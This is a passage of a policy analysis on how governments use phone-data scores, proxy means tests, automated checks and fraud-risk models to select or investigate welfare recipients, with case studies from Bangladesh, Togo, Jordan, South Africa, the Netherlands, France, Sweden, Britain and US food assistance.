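Phone scores were also 10% to 14% less precise when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. That loss is nearly as large as the phone scores' advantage over choosing whole areas, so a government that kept using an old model might do almost as well by paying everyone in the poorest places.

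### Households without phones in Afghanistan

The Afghan study tested phone scores against the list of ultra-poor households. Records from one phone company matched 535 of the 2,814 households in the survey. Among these, phone scores identified 42% of the ultra-poor, close to the 45% for measured consumption and 49% for assets. In such a small sample, these differences could easily be due to chance. Combining all three measures identified 55%.

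Among ultra-poor households, 28% had no phone, compared with 12% of other households. Even with perfect scores, a programme that gave nothing to people without phones would have missed at least 28% of its target group.

Aiken and colleagues tested two ways of ranking households without phones, using a sample weighted so that 16% of households had none. Ranking those households last gave an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than a lottery, while ranking them first gave 0.68, only slightly below the figures for consumption and assets. They conclude that phone scores still work well if households without phones are given priority.

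That conclusion is too generous for a programme of this size. AUC describes the whole ranking, but the simulated programme had only as many places as there were ultra-poor households, about 5.5% of the sample. If households without phones came first, they would have filled every place, chosen at random, and phone scores would have made no difference. Recall was 11% with these households first and 12% with them last, compared with 5% for a lottery. Putting them first would also give people a reason to hide their phones.

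The same rule would not suit every country either. In the Bangladeshi study, only 4% of households had no phone, and those households were on average no poorer than the rest.

### Accuracy and cost in Bangladesh and Togo

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) is the first direct comparison of phone scores, proxy means tests and selection by neighbours. In 2023, GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, using phone scores to try to reach the poorest 21% of households. The researchers measured the consumption of 5,006 households and obtained phone records from all four companies in the area. They also held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, where 12 to 25 residents identified the poorest households.

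The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households. A ten-question scorecard found 42%, phone scores 32%, the neighbourhood meetings 26% and a lottery 21%. By this estimate, phone scores, the method GiveDirectly used, missed about two thirds of the households it was meant to reach. Adding phone data to the proxy means test did not improve it. Phone scores did poorly partly because people in a single district are more alike than those in a whole country. In Togo, with a national sample, phone scores found 50% of the poorest 29%, and a proxy means test found 63%.

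The test may understate how well the community meetings identified people in need. Residents ranked people by their general standing rather than their consumption, and they were more likely than the models to choose widows and widowers. If the residents' idea of need was the better one, the test counted some of their good choices as errors.

Accuracy costs money that could have gone to recipients. With a fixed budget,

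payment per household = (budget − cost of screening) ÷ number of recipients.

To weigh the two, Aiken and colleagues assumed that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. They expressed each method's benefit as a share of what perfect selection at no cost would achieve. Both programmes had a budget of about $5 million, to screen about 100,000 households in Bangladesh and 207,000 in Togo.

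| | Bangladesh, proxy means test | Bangladesh, phone scores | Togo, proxy means test | Togo, phone scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 52% | 32% | 63% | 50% |
| Cost of screening | $177,900 | $46,600 | $311,650 | $46,600 |
| Payment per household | $229 | $236 | $78 | $82 |
| Share of possible benefit | 58.5% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 68.1% |

In Bangladesh, using phone scores saved $7 per recipient but lowered the programme's recall by 20 points, and the saving did not justify the loss. In Togo, the saving slightly outweighed the loss of accuracy, because the same budget had to cover twice as many households and accuracy fell by less.

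The result for Togo could be biased in either direction. The sample contained only households with matching phone records, which makes the phone scores look better, whereas in Bangladesh households without records were placed last. But the cost of the proxy means test in Togo works out at about $1.25 per household, the unusually low figure from Bangladesh, which favors the proxy means test. At $4, the median in other studies, payments under the proxy means test would have been about $69.

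Whether phone scores do better than a proxy means test depends mostly on the budget per household screened. If a proxy means test costs $4 per household, phone scores do better when the budget is below $15 per household on the Bangladeshi figures, or below $51 on those from Togo. Screening all 41 million households in Bangladesh would cost about $51 million even at $1.25 each, and some of the government's cash programmes have budgets of only $10 million. A programme that small could not afford its own survey, though it could share a registry with others.

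Aiken and colleagues applied these thresholds to the cash-assistance budgets of 95 countries. A proxy means test was the better choice in 66 of them, and phone scores were better in 10. In the other 19, the better choice depended on whether phone scores would work as well as they did in Togo or as badly as they did in Bangladesh. A government could find that out only by measuring consumption in a sample of its population.

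## What happens between selection and payment

Recall figures for phone scores and proxy means tests are calculated as if everyone the model selects gets paid. But some of these people never apply, some fail an identity check, and some are never paid. A model's recall is therefore an upper limit on the programme's recall. In rural Togo, for example, only about 29% of the people eligible for Novissi managed to register.

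### Four rates multiplied together

The share of the target group that a programme reaches is a product:

share reached = share with a record × share selected × share who apply or are matched × share paid

Each rate applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. The next table follows 1,000 people in the target group of a hypothetical programme where none of the four rates looks alarming.

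| Step | Rate | People left | People lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a record | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Selected by the model | 65% | 585 | 315 |
| Apply or are matched | 75% | 439 | 146 |
| Paid | 90% | 395 | 44 |

The programme reaches about 40% of its target group, although evaluating the model alone would give a recall of 65%. The model causes the largest loss, but the other three steps together lose 290 people, nearly as many. Raising the model's recall to 75% would bring the share reached to 46%, but would usually take much better data. Raising the application rate from 75% to 90% would bring that share to 47%. There is often room for such a gain. In Britain's Warm Home Discount, for example, about 30% of benefit claimants miss the rebate because of how officials match them to energy accounts.

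In some programmes, people apply before the agency ranks them. The order does not change the result as long as each rate describes people who got through the earlier steps. Multiplying rates measured separately across the whole target group is a mistake, because the same people often fail at several steps. For example, someone without a phone may be missing from the records and also unable to apply online, and the calculation would count that loss twice.

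### Takaful in Jordan

Jordan launched Takaful, a cash transfer for poor households, in 2019 with help from the World Bank. The National Aid Fund (NAF), a government agency, runs the program, which is now called the Unified Cash Transfer. The fullest account of its rules is Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which draws on 70 interviews and on replies from NAF and the Bank. *Automated Neglect* explains how families lose the transfer, but the interviewees were not a random sample, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how many families lose it.

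NAF first applies fixed conditions. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the head of the household may not work for the public sector or the military, and the household must be below the official poverty line. NAF checks these conditions against a registry that links the records of 37 government agencies. NAF also excludes any family that owns a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more.

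A formula with 57 indicators then ranks the remaining households, and NAF applies a quota cutoff, accepting households from the poorest up until it has filled its places. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 70% of applicants would have got nothing however accurate the formula was.

An older car lowers a family's chances but does not disqualify the family. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, residents told Human Rights Watch that they needed their old cars to fetch water. "The car destroyed us," said a woman whose family had lost the transfer. Some owners had put their cars in other people's names, and a local activist had six or seven registered in his name.

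High electricity use also counts against applicants, although poor families may use more because their flats are badly insulated and their appliances are old. A larger household helps a family's application, but NAF counts only Jordanian members. A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children usually counts as a household of one, because she cannot pass her citizenship on to them.

The application form introduced a further error. NAF asks for income and living expenses, and uses the reported income if it is higher than the formula's estimate. Officials said that reported expenses could exceed income by about 20%, a limit they set to prevent false answers after finding that many applicants claimed high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed, who earned 250 dinars a month in an Amman coffee shop, had expenses of 460 dinars. To report them in full, he would have had to claim an income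 of at least 383 dinars, so he reported lower expenses instead. Another man, who had lost his job, entered an income of 300 dinars to get past an error message. He said the figure was untrue, and it made his family look richer.

Applying for the benefit and collecting it also cost money. One man whose phone was too slow for the website paid 5 dinars for a bus and a shop's help with the form, then 3.5 dinars in fees to withdraw his first payment, out of a benefit of 101 dinars. NAF had opened 290 registration centres and sent out vehicles to register people in remote areas, but it planned to phase out these services because it believed people were getting used to applying online. In a survey from early 2020, 74% of respondents in the south had applied at a centre, compared with 28% in the region around the capital.

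NAF replied that, apart from the rules on newer cars and larger businesses, no single indicator excludes anyone, and that about a quarter of recipients own a car. This shows that a family with an old car can still qualify, but not how many poor families would have qualified if they hadn't owned one. NAF refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing".

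The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in Jordan. A programme can fit that description and still miss most of the poor, because the description depends only on who receives the money. The International Labour Organization found that, even with Takaful, Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of those officially classified as poor.

The programme has grown since the investigation, to more than 170,000 households a month in 2023, and the World Bank (2024) has described it as recognised "best practice". There is still no good public estimate of its recall. Alhawarin and Selwaness (*Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?*, 2026) found in a 2025 survey that 16% of the least wealthy tenth of Jordanian households received social assistance, but they warn that the questionnaire probably did not capture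 Takaful. They also found that the average NAF transfer, adjusted for inflation, fell from 118 dinars a month in 2016 to 100 in 2025.

Jordan's government has adopted a social protection strategy that runs to 2033 and is building a new social registry. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that the ministry expected to launch the registry by June 2026, about six months late.

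### Who gives up when applying is hard

Some economists defend difficult applications by arguing that only people who badly need the money will put up with them. If that is right, the 146 people lost at the third step in the table would be the least needy of those selected. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested this with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food stamps but did not receive them. They told one group that its members were likely to qualify, told a second group the same and offered help with the application, and left a third group alone.

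Within nine months, 6% of the people left alone had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the information and 18% of those who also got help. The people who enrolled because of the information or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without either, so the obstacles had held back the less needy more often, as the theory predicts. But they were still poor enough to qualify, so helping them raised the programme's recall even though it lowered the average need of its recipients.

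*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found the opposite for disability benefits in the United States. When the government closed local offices where people could get help with their claims, the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, while applications fell by only 10%. The closures therefore disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. The effect was largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

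The results differ partly because hardship can make a benefit both more valuable and harder to claim. Food stamps pay more to people with lower incomes, which gives the poorest a stronger reason to persist. A flat grant that people can claim only online pays everyone the same amount, and the poorest applicants are the least likely to have a smartphone. The disability study is probably the better guide to such a grant, though neither experiment tested one.

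### Automated checks in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have less than R624 a month to live on. About 15 million people are on its system, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks them automatically every month. It looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money has entered each person's account.

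SASSA applies fixed rules, under which an applicant whose deposits exceed R624 fails. The regulations call the checks a "proxy means test". Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, discusses the case as a warning about AI, although the checks use no weights and no model trained on a survey. R-squared and regression towards the mean therefore don't apply, but the checks exclude people in much the same way as a programme that uses a score, because a deposit is also only a proxy for income.

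Suppose a woman earns R500 a month from casual work and her sister sends her R200 for school shoes. Her deposits total R700, so she loses that month's grant, although her earnings are well below the limit. The same would happen if she received the R200 for a neighbour without a bank account. SASSA's own reports called the bank check a blunt instrument, according to the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a challenge by two non-profit groups.

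Both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable. People stayed on the lists for student aid or unemployment insurance after their payments had ended. The two groups cited a 2021 estimate that the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from how often people move in and out of work and from the unemployment data being one to two years old. They did not examine a sample of refusals, and the estimate predates the current rules, so it is a reason for concern but not a measured error rate.

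Monthly checks make even a small error rate serious. If each eligible person had a 5% chance of being wrongly refused each month, independently of other months, only 54% would get through a year without losing a payment. A person with an outdated database entry is worse off, because they fail the check every month until somebody corrects it.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations ended every way of applying except online, gave the bank check priority over the databases, and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Gaffley attributes a steep fall in recipients to the digital process, but these figures don't show how much of the drop was due to that process and how much to the lower income limit. After a legal settlement raised the limit to R624, approvals recovered to 8.3 million by March 2023, although the automated checks continued.

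The court's figures also allow a rough calculation of the programme's recall. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit. If all 8.3 million approved applicants were among them, SASSA selected 45% of its target group. Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants then went unpaid each month, which would reduce the share reached to about 40%. The figures come from different dates. The Treasury also denies that it should have budgeted for about 18 million people, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

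### The ruling and the appeal

In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled that much of this system was unconstitutional. He struck down the database and bank checks and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes gifts and one-off payments. He also ruled that the failure to pay approved applicants was unlawful, and told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. He concluded that the government had kept using checks it knew were inaccurate in order to limit the number of recipients and save money.

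The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury said a wider grant would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. Counsel for SASSA said that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". Counsel for the two groups answered that the order only adds an option for the minority who cannot apply online, and that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change the eligibility criteria.

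The groups have the better argument on applications, since the order leaves the website in place, but the state's case is stronger on the means test. Without the two automated checks, the regulations would leave SASSA only the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire, and the Treasury argued that the grant would then become universal in practice. A bank check that ignored gifts and one-off payments would be a compromise, but bank records don't show what a deposit was for.

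The court had not given judgment by late November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has extended the grant, which about 8 million people receive, to March 2028. A permanent replacement is on hold until the ruling. Inflation makes an absolute cutoff stricter every year if it isn't raised. The grant's income limit has stayed at R624 since 2022, while the official food poverty line has risen to R855, according to Roberts (2026) in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*.

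### What appeals can and cannot correct

An appeals system can correct a wrongful refusal only if the person uses it and the reviewer looks at something new. In a 2020 survey of applicants to Jordan's Takaful programme, 67% had not heard of its helpline and 75% did not know that they could complain about registration. If 10% of the 315 people the model missed in the hypothetical programme appealed and half of them won, about 16 would gain a place, and at the later rates 11 of those would be paid.

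In South Africa, appeals are common but almost always fail. SASSA refused about 2.5 million applications for April 2022, and a tribunal received 1.17 million appeals for that month, according to official figures published by People's Assembly, a website that monitors the country's parliament. Nearly half of the refusals led to an appeal. By 2024, the authorities had turned down more than 98% of roughly 10 million appeals, the George Herald (2024) reported. The number of people who appealed is smaller, because someone refused every month can appeal every month.

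Such a low success rate is only weak evidence that the original decisions were right. The regulations barred appellants from submitting anything they had not included in their application, and the tribunal consulted the same kinds of records again, which will usually produce the same result. Counsel for the state told the appeal court that applicants can first have the databases corrected, but this leaves poor people to chase errors in the government's own records. The government has conceded that appeals should allow new evidence. The Citizen quotes John Mokoele, the official in charge of appeals, as saying that most appellants now realise "that even appealing may not yield positive results".

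An appeal can settle an error of fact if there is new evidence. NAF turned down a man in Burbaita when government records still listed a car he had transferred to someone else 15 days earlier. A transfer document would prove his case.

The widow in the earlier example has nothing to correct, because her answers and the arithmetic were right and only the prediction was wrong. She could win only if the rules let her prove what her household consumes, which the agency cannot afford to measure. The South African woman with the R200 gift is in a better position, at least under the High Court's definition, because the law there sets a limit on income itself and she could show where the money came from.

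Home visits offer a partial remedy because an official may notice hardship that the registry does not record. NAF uses the visits to correct its data and then ranks the household again. But visits also bring back the personal judgement that formulas were supposed to remove. One couple in Amman said that an interviewer on a video call asked them to point the camera at "something messy". When the number of places is fixed, a household that wins its appeal takes another household's place, unless the agency has kept money in reserve.

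## Scores that choose whose benefits are investigated

People who have been selected for a benefit and paid can still lose it when the agency checks their claim. Agencies can examine only a small share of claims closely, so many use a risk score to choose which ones. Here the score is meant to find incorrect claims, and the people harmed are those the model flags by mistake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

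In a hypothetical agency with 100,000 claims, 3,000 (3%) contain an error. A model catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims, so it flags 1,800 claims with errors and 4,850 without. Its precision is therefore 1,800 out of 6,650, or 27%, and almost three in four of the people it flags have correct claims. Precision is low because correct claims outnumber incorrect ones by 32 to 1. The model is still far better than chance, since a random check of 6,650 claims would find only about 200 errors.

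Raising the cutoff disturbs fewer people and misses more errors. The next table adds three other cutoffs for the same invented model.

| Errors caught | False positive rate | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3% | 450 | 291 | 61% |
| 35% | 1.5% | 1,050 | 1,455 | 42% |
| 60% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,850 | 27% |
| 80% | 15% | 2,400 | 14,550 | 14% |

Moving from the second row to the third catches 750 more errors but also means investigating 3,395 more people whose claims are correct. This is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 4.5 times as bad as investigating someone whose claim is correct.

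Precision also depends on what the agency counts as an error. If its definition covered 18% of claims instead of 3%, the model in the third row would have a precision of 72%. Reported rates vary by about this much. In Amsterdam, an advisory council of claimants and advocates put fraud at around 3% of welfare applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that Rotterdam found some breach of the rules in about 21% of recipients it checked at random. France's family benefits fund found a large and lasting overpayment in 18% of randomly checked files, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The last two figures include honest mistakes, so a model that is fairly good at finding errors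 can still be poor at finding fraud.

### What a flag leads to

Some people flagged in Rotterdam were asked for bank statements and proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to reduced or terminated benefits, or to large repayment demands. In Amsterdam, investigators can summon applicants to city hall and visit them unannounced, and payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

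The harm is greatest when an agency treats the flag as proof of fraud. Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in the first two years of its detection system, MiDAS, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The state later reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

An investigation can also help claimants, though few would choose a home visit as a way to learn that they are owed money. About a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct is owed to the claimant.

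### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It was trained to predict the outcomes of earlier investigations.

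The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this refers to precision, about 32% of its flags were correct. An AI ethicist who examined the test results for Braun and colleagues called the model "essentially random guessing". That description is too harsh if the city's figure is correct, but the gain is small for a system that used so much personal information.

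The training data were a serious weakness. About half the people in them had broken a rule, because investigators had chosen many of them after anonymous tips or in campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Only 52 were under 27, although a representative sample as large as the training data would have included about 880, so the model scored young people mostly by extrapolation. Age nevertheless affected the score more than any other trait, and young people scored highest.

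Braun and colleagues, who worked with Lighthouse Reports, obtained the model from the city, and also obtained the training data, without names, because of a mistake by the city. They first compared how often each group scored in the top tenth. They then changed one trait at a time for everyone in the data and scored the results. When everyone was recorded as having poor Dutch, 2.2 times as many people scored above the cutoff as when everyone was recorded as having good Dutch. Recording everyone as a woman instead of a man raised the number by a quarter. Parents were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was 1.09 when having one child was the only trait changed, so most of the difference came from other traits that tend to go with having children.

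The effects of different traits also added up, so that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. Some of these invented people may have had combinations of traits that are rare in real life, so the results are more reliable on who was more likely to be flagged than on how much more likely.

These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher score was a mistake. The city withheld the results of its investigations, so outsiders could not check whether mothers or people with poor Dutch had more errors in their claims. Even if the results showed more errors for these groups, the reason may be that past investigations focused on them.

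Rotterdam defended the model by saying that finding a change in someone's circumstances early prevents a larger debt later. It accepted the findings on bias and said it had reached similar ones itself. It had changed the model's variables four times but could not remove the bias. The model's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city put the model on hold in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, instead dates the end of the model to 2023, after the investigation appeared. The city was working on a replacement when the investigation came out.

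### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Smart Check used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out age, gender, nationality and postcode. Its method, an explainable boosting machine, lets people see how each fact affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

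Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the model through three stages, using results the city calculated on its own data. In the first stage, the city scored applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

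The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, widened.

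In the third stage, a pilot in 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that warranted investigation. With so few applications, chance could explain part of the difference between groups, but the city could not rule out discrimination.

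Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low. More than half of the 3,400 past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data overstates everyone's risk. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%:

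(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096, and 0.096 ÷ 1.096 ≈ 9%.

This is only an illustration, because the caseworkers' 7% does not measure how many applications deserved investigation. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer flags but might not have removed the differences between groups.

Before the pilot, the city argued in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It was fair to compare the model with the existing process, and few agencies do so. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The project's manager wanted another year to improve the model, but the alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

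Caseworkers now choose whom to investigate again, with the biases the city had measured. Stopping use of the model was still reasonable because it had failed to reduce the number of investigations, which was its main purpose. The advisory council had objected from the start that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when so few committed fraud. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

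### France's family benefits score

CNAF pays benefits to 13.8 million households, and every month a model scores each of them for the risk of a large overpayment, defined as at least €600 over at least six months. Local offices receive a list of files ranked from highest score to lowest. They carried out 166,000 checks from this list in 2024, down from about 254,000 in 2021. The 2024 checks made up less than 1% of all checks, most of which are automatic comparisons of records, but 46% of those that officials made in person. Officials classed 7% of the cases checked from the list as fraud.

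A new version came into use in January 2026. CNAF trained it on 12,000 files chosen at random and checked, so the data do not reflect investigators' past suspicions, which was the worst problem in Rotterdam. The new version uses logistic regression with 17 variables. A second model, with 11 variables, covers the period since March 2025, when most claimants began to receive income forms already filled in from payroll records. CNAF left out gender, nationality, address, past investigations and how often people contact their office.

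The score still affects some groups more than others. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, reports that 31% of lone parents have a large overpayment, compared with 18% of all claimants, and that lone parents account for 27% of all such overpayments. This implies that they are about 16% of claimants. Under the previous model, however, they made up 43% of the top 5% of scores and 49% of the top 1%.

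Lone parents' share of the highest scores is thus much larger than their share of the errors. A ranking by risk puts groups with an above-average risk near the top, and the fewer files an office checks, the larger those groups' share of the checks. CNAF expects lone parents' share to fall to between 40% and 43% if offices check the top 5% of files instead of the top 1%. Checking more people would spread the burden more evenly but also disturb more people whose claims are correct. Whether the score is unfair to lone parents depends on the definition of fairness.

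La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief for the digital rights group and 14 other organisations, argues that the score discriminates. Drawing on an internal CNAF study, it lists other groups over-represented in the top 5%, including households with children, the unemployed and couples with at least one foreign partner. It also objects to variables that track poverty directly. In the first model, receiving more than €250 a month of the prime d'activité, a top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 2.7, while an income of at least twice the minimum wage halves them.

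CNAF replies that these variables reflect how the benefits work. Recipients of the top-up must frequently declare several kinds of income, and 42% of households that receive more than €250 a month from it have a large overpayment, compared with 4% of those earning twice the minimum wage. Random selection would not take that difference into account. CNAF adds that its score picks fewer households with no income than random checks would, because these households have less to declare wrongly.

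CNAF's figures support its claim that the variables predict overpayments, but they do not show that investigating claimants is the best response to errors caused by complicated rules. Members of CNAF's ethics committee suggested comparing score-based checks with a campaign to prevent mistakes, according to the minutes in *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). The pre-filled income forms may reduce overpayments more than a better score could.

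The two sides also disagree about how much the score determines who is checked. CNAF says that officials use their own judgement, and that 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went unchecked for a year. But according to its working group's minutes, almost all files in the top 1% of scores are checked. Officials therefore seem to have discretion over many high-scoring files, but little over those with the very highest scores.

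The committee also asked why the model is used to find only overpayments, when mistakes can also lead to underpayments. CNAF answered that 90% of underpayments are eventually corrected without such a search, but only 40% of overpayments are. This is a sensible reason to look for overpayments first, but it still leaves one underpayment in ten uncorrected, and those households may badly need the money.

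CNAF published the new model's code on 15 January 2026, although it had previously refused to release the version in use. The case was then before France's highest administrative court, and ten more organisations had just joined it, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). CNAF plans to move staff towards checks selected by the score as pre-filled forms make other checks unnecessary. It has also lengthened the minimum gap between two score-selected checks to 24 months. In April 2026 CNAF reported that it had detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million, but this total covers every kind of check, so it is weak evidence about the score.

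### Sweden and Britain

In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of the model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to choose which claims to investigate. The claims were for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The analysis used data on about 6,000 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, roughly 1,000 of them chosen at random. The model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. This is stronger evidence than the Rotterdam tests, because the random group shows how common errors were among people the model would not have picked. The data were seven years old, however, and may not describe later versions of the model. The agency said its system complied with Swedish law, and it refused to disclose the details because they could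 help people evade the system.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to cover the wait for a first payment. In December 2024 The Guardian reported on the department's fairness analysis, obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model wrongly selected for investigation. The department blacked out which groups were worse affected, and it had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It said the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination because an official always makes the final decision, and it kept using the model.

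An official's review can prevent a wrongful refusal, but it takes time, and people ask for an advance because they need the money soon. Judging the harm would require the department to report how long wrongly flagged applicants waited, as well as how many it refused.

### AI review in American food assistance

In the United States, the federal government has always paid the full cost of food assistance under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), while the states decide who gets it. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of the benefits itself. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. It was 10.62% nationally in fiscal year 2025, and 35 states could have to pay based on that year's figures.

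Several states have therefore bought software to find errors. Michigan's system, which checks cases before approval, carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in possible errors, or about $9 a review, according to Blake. The state has not disclosed how often the system flags a case wrongly. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that scores cases for risk, and its supplier says it helped identify $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says nobody has wrongly lost benefits or had them delayed as a result. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning. The states say caseworkers still make every decision.

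Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared three ways of choosing which cases a second official should check before payment. The data came from federally required reviews, in which state auditors re-examine a random sample of recipients' cases. The first method used a risk model, trained on audits from 2022 and 2023 and tested on those from 2024, to rank cases by their chance of an error. Reviewers then had to search each case for errors. In the second, a language model would read the file and point to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that did not match a payslip. The third combined the two.

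Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below it, the risk model 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both the risk model and the combined method got below 6%, the risk model typically took about seven times as much staff time. AI flags alone did badly in states such as Massachusetts, because a job that an applicant never mentioned does not appear in the file. Even a risk model that perfectly identified the cases with errors would require three times as much staff time as the combined method, because reviewers would still have to find the error in each case.

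Chohlas-Wood assumed, without having a language model read any files, that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. The simulation included other values for the first figure but never varied the second separately. At 80% precision, reviewers would see one false flag for every four real errors. At the 27% precision in the base-rate example, they would see nearly eleven false flags for every four real errors, and each false flag could mean a delay or a demand for more documents. The combined method might still be cheaper for the state, since it kept a fourfold advantage when each flag took twice as long to check. But applicants would bear much of the extra burden, which the simulation does not count.

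The incentive also leaves out wrongful denials. If a family is entitled to $300 a month, paying it either $400 or $200 adds $100 to the state's errors, so the rule gives states a reason to correct underpayments. But wrongly refusing the family doesn't change the main error rate, because the federal government estimates that rate from a sample of households that receive benefits. A finance commentator quoted by Blake notes that the government measures wrongful denials separately.

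A state could therefore meet the target by losing the families whose cases are hardest to get right. For example, a state that pays out $1 billion with $70 million in errors has an error rate of 7% and would owe at least $50 million. If longer forms and repeated requests for documents drove away households that accounted for $50 million of benefits and $15 million of errors, the rate would fall to 5.8% and the state would owe nothing, even though it had not corrected any payments. People with irregular earnings are the most likely to drop out, since their cases produce many of the errors and need the most paperwork.

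Chohlas-Wood recommends that trials of these tools measure delays, demands for documents and access to the right benefit, as well as the error rate. States will have to measure these other outcomes voluntarily, because the penalty depends only on the error rate.

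## Which groups are missed, and what a fair cutoff would equalise

Whether CNAF's fraud score is unfair to lone parents depends on what a fair score must equalise between groups, and the same question arises when a score selects people for a grant. Critics of fraud scores usually compare false positive rates. A grant programme does harm by missing poor households, so it is more useful to compare recall, the share of each group's poor households that the programme selects. Recall can differ widely between groups even if the score is calibrated and every household faces the same cutoff.

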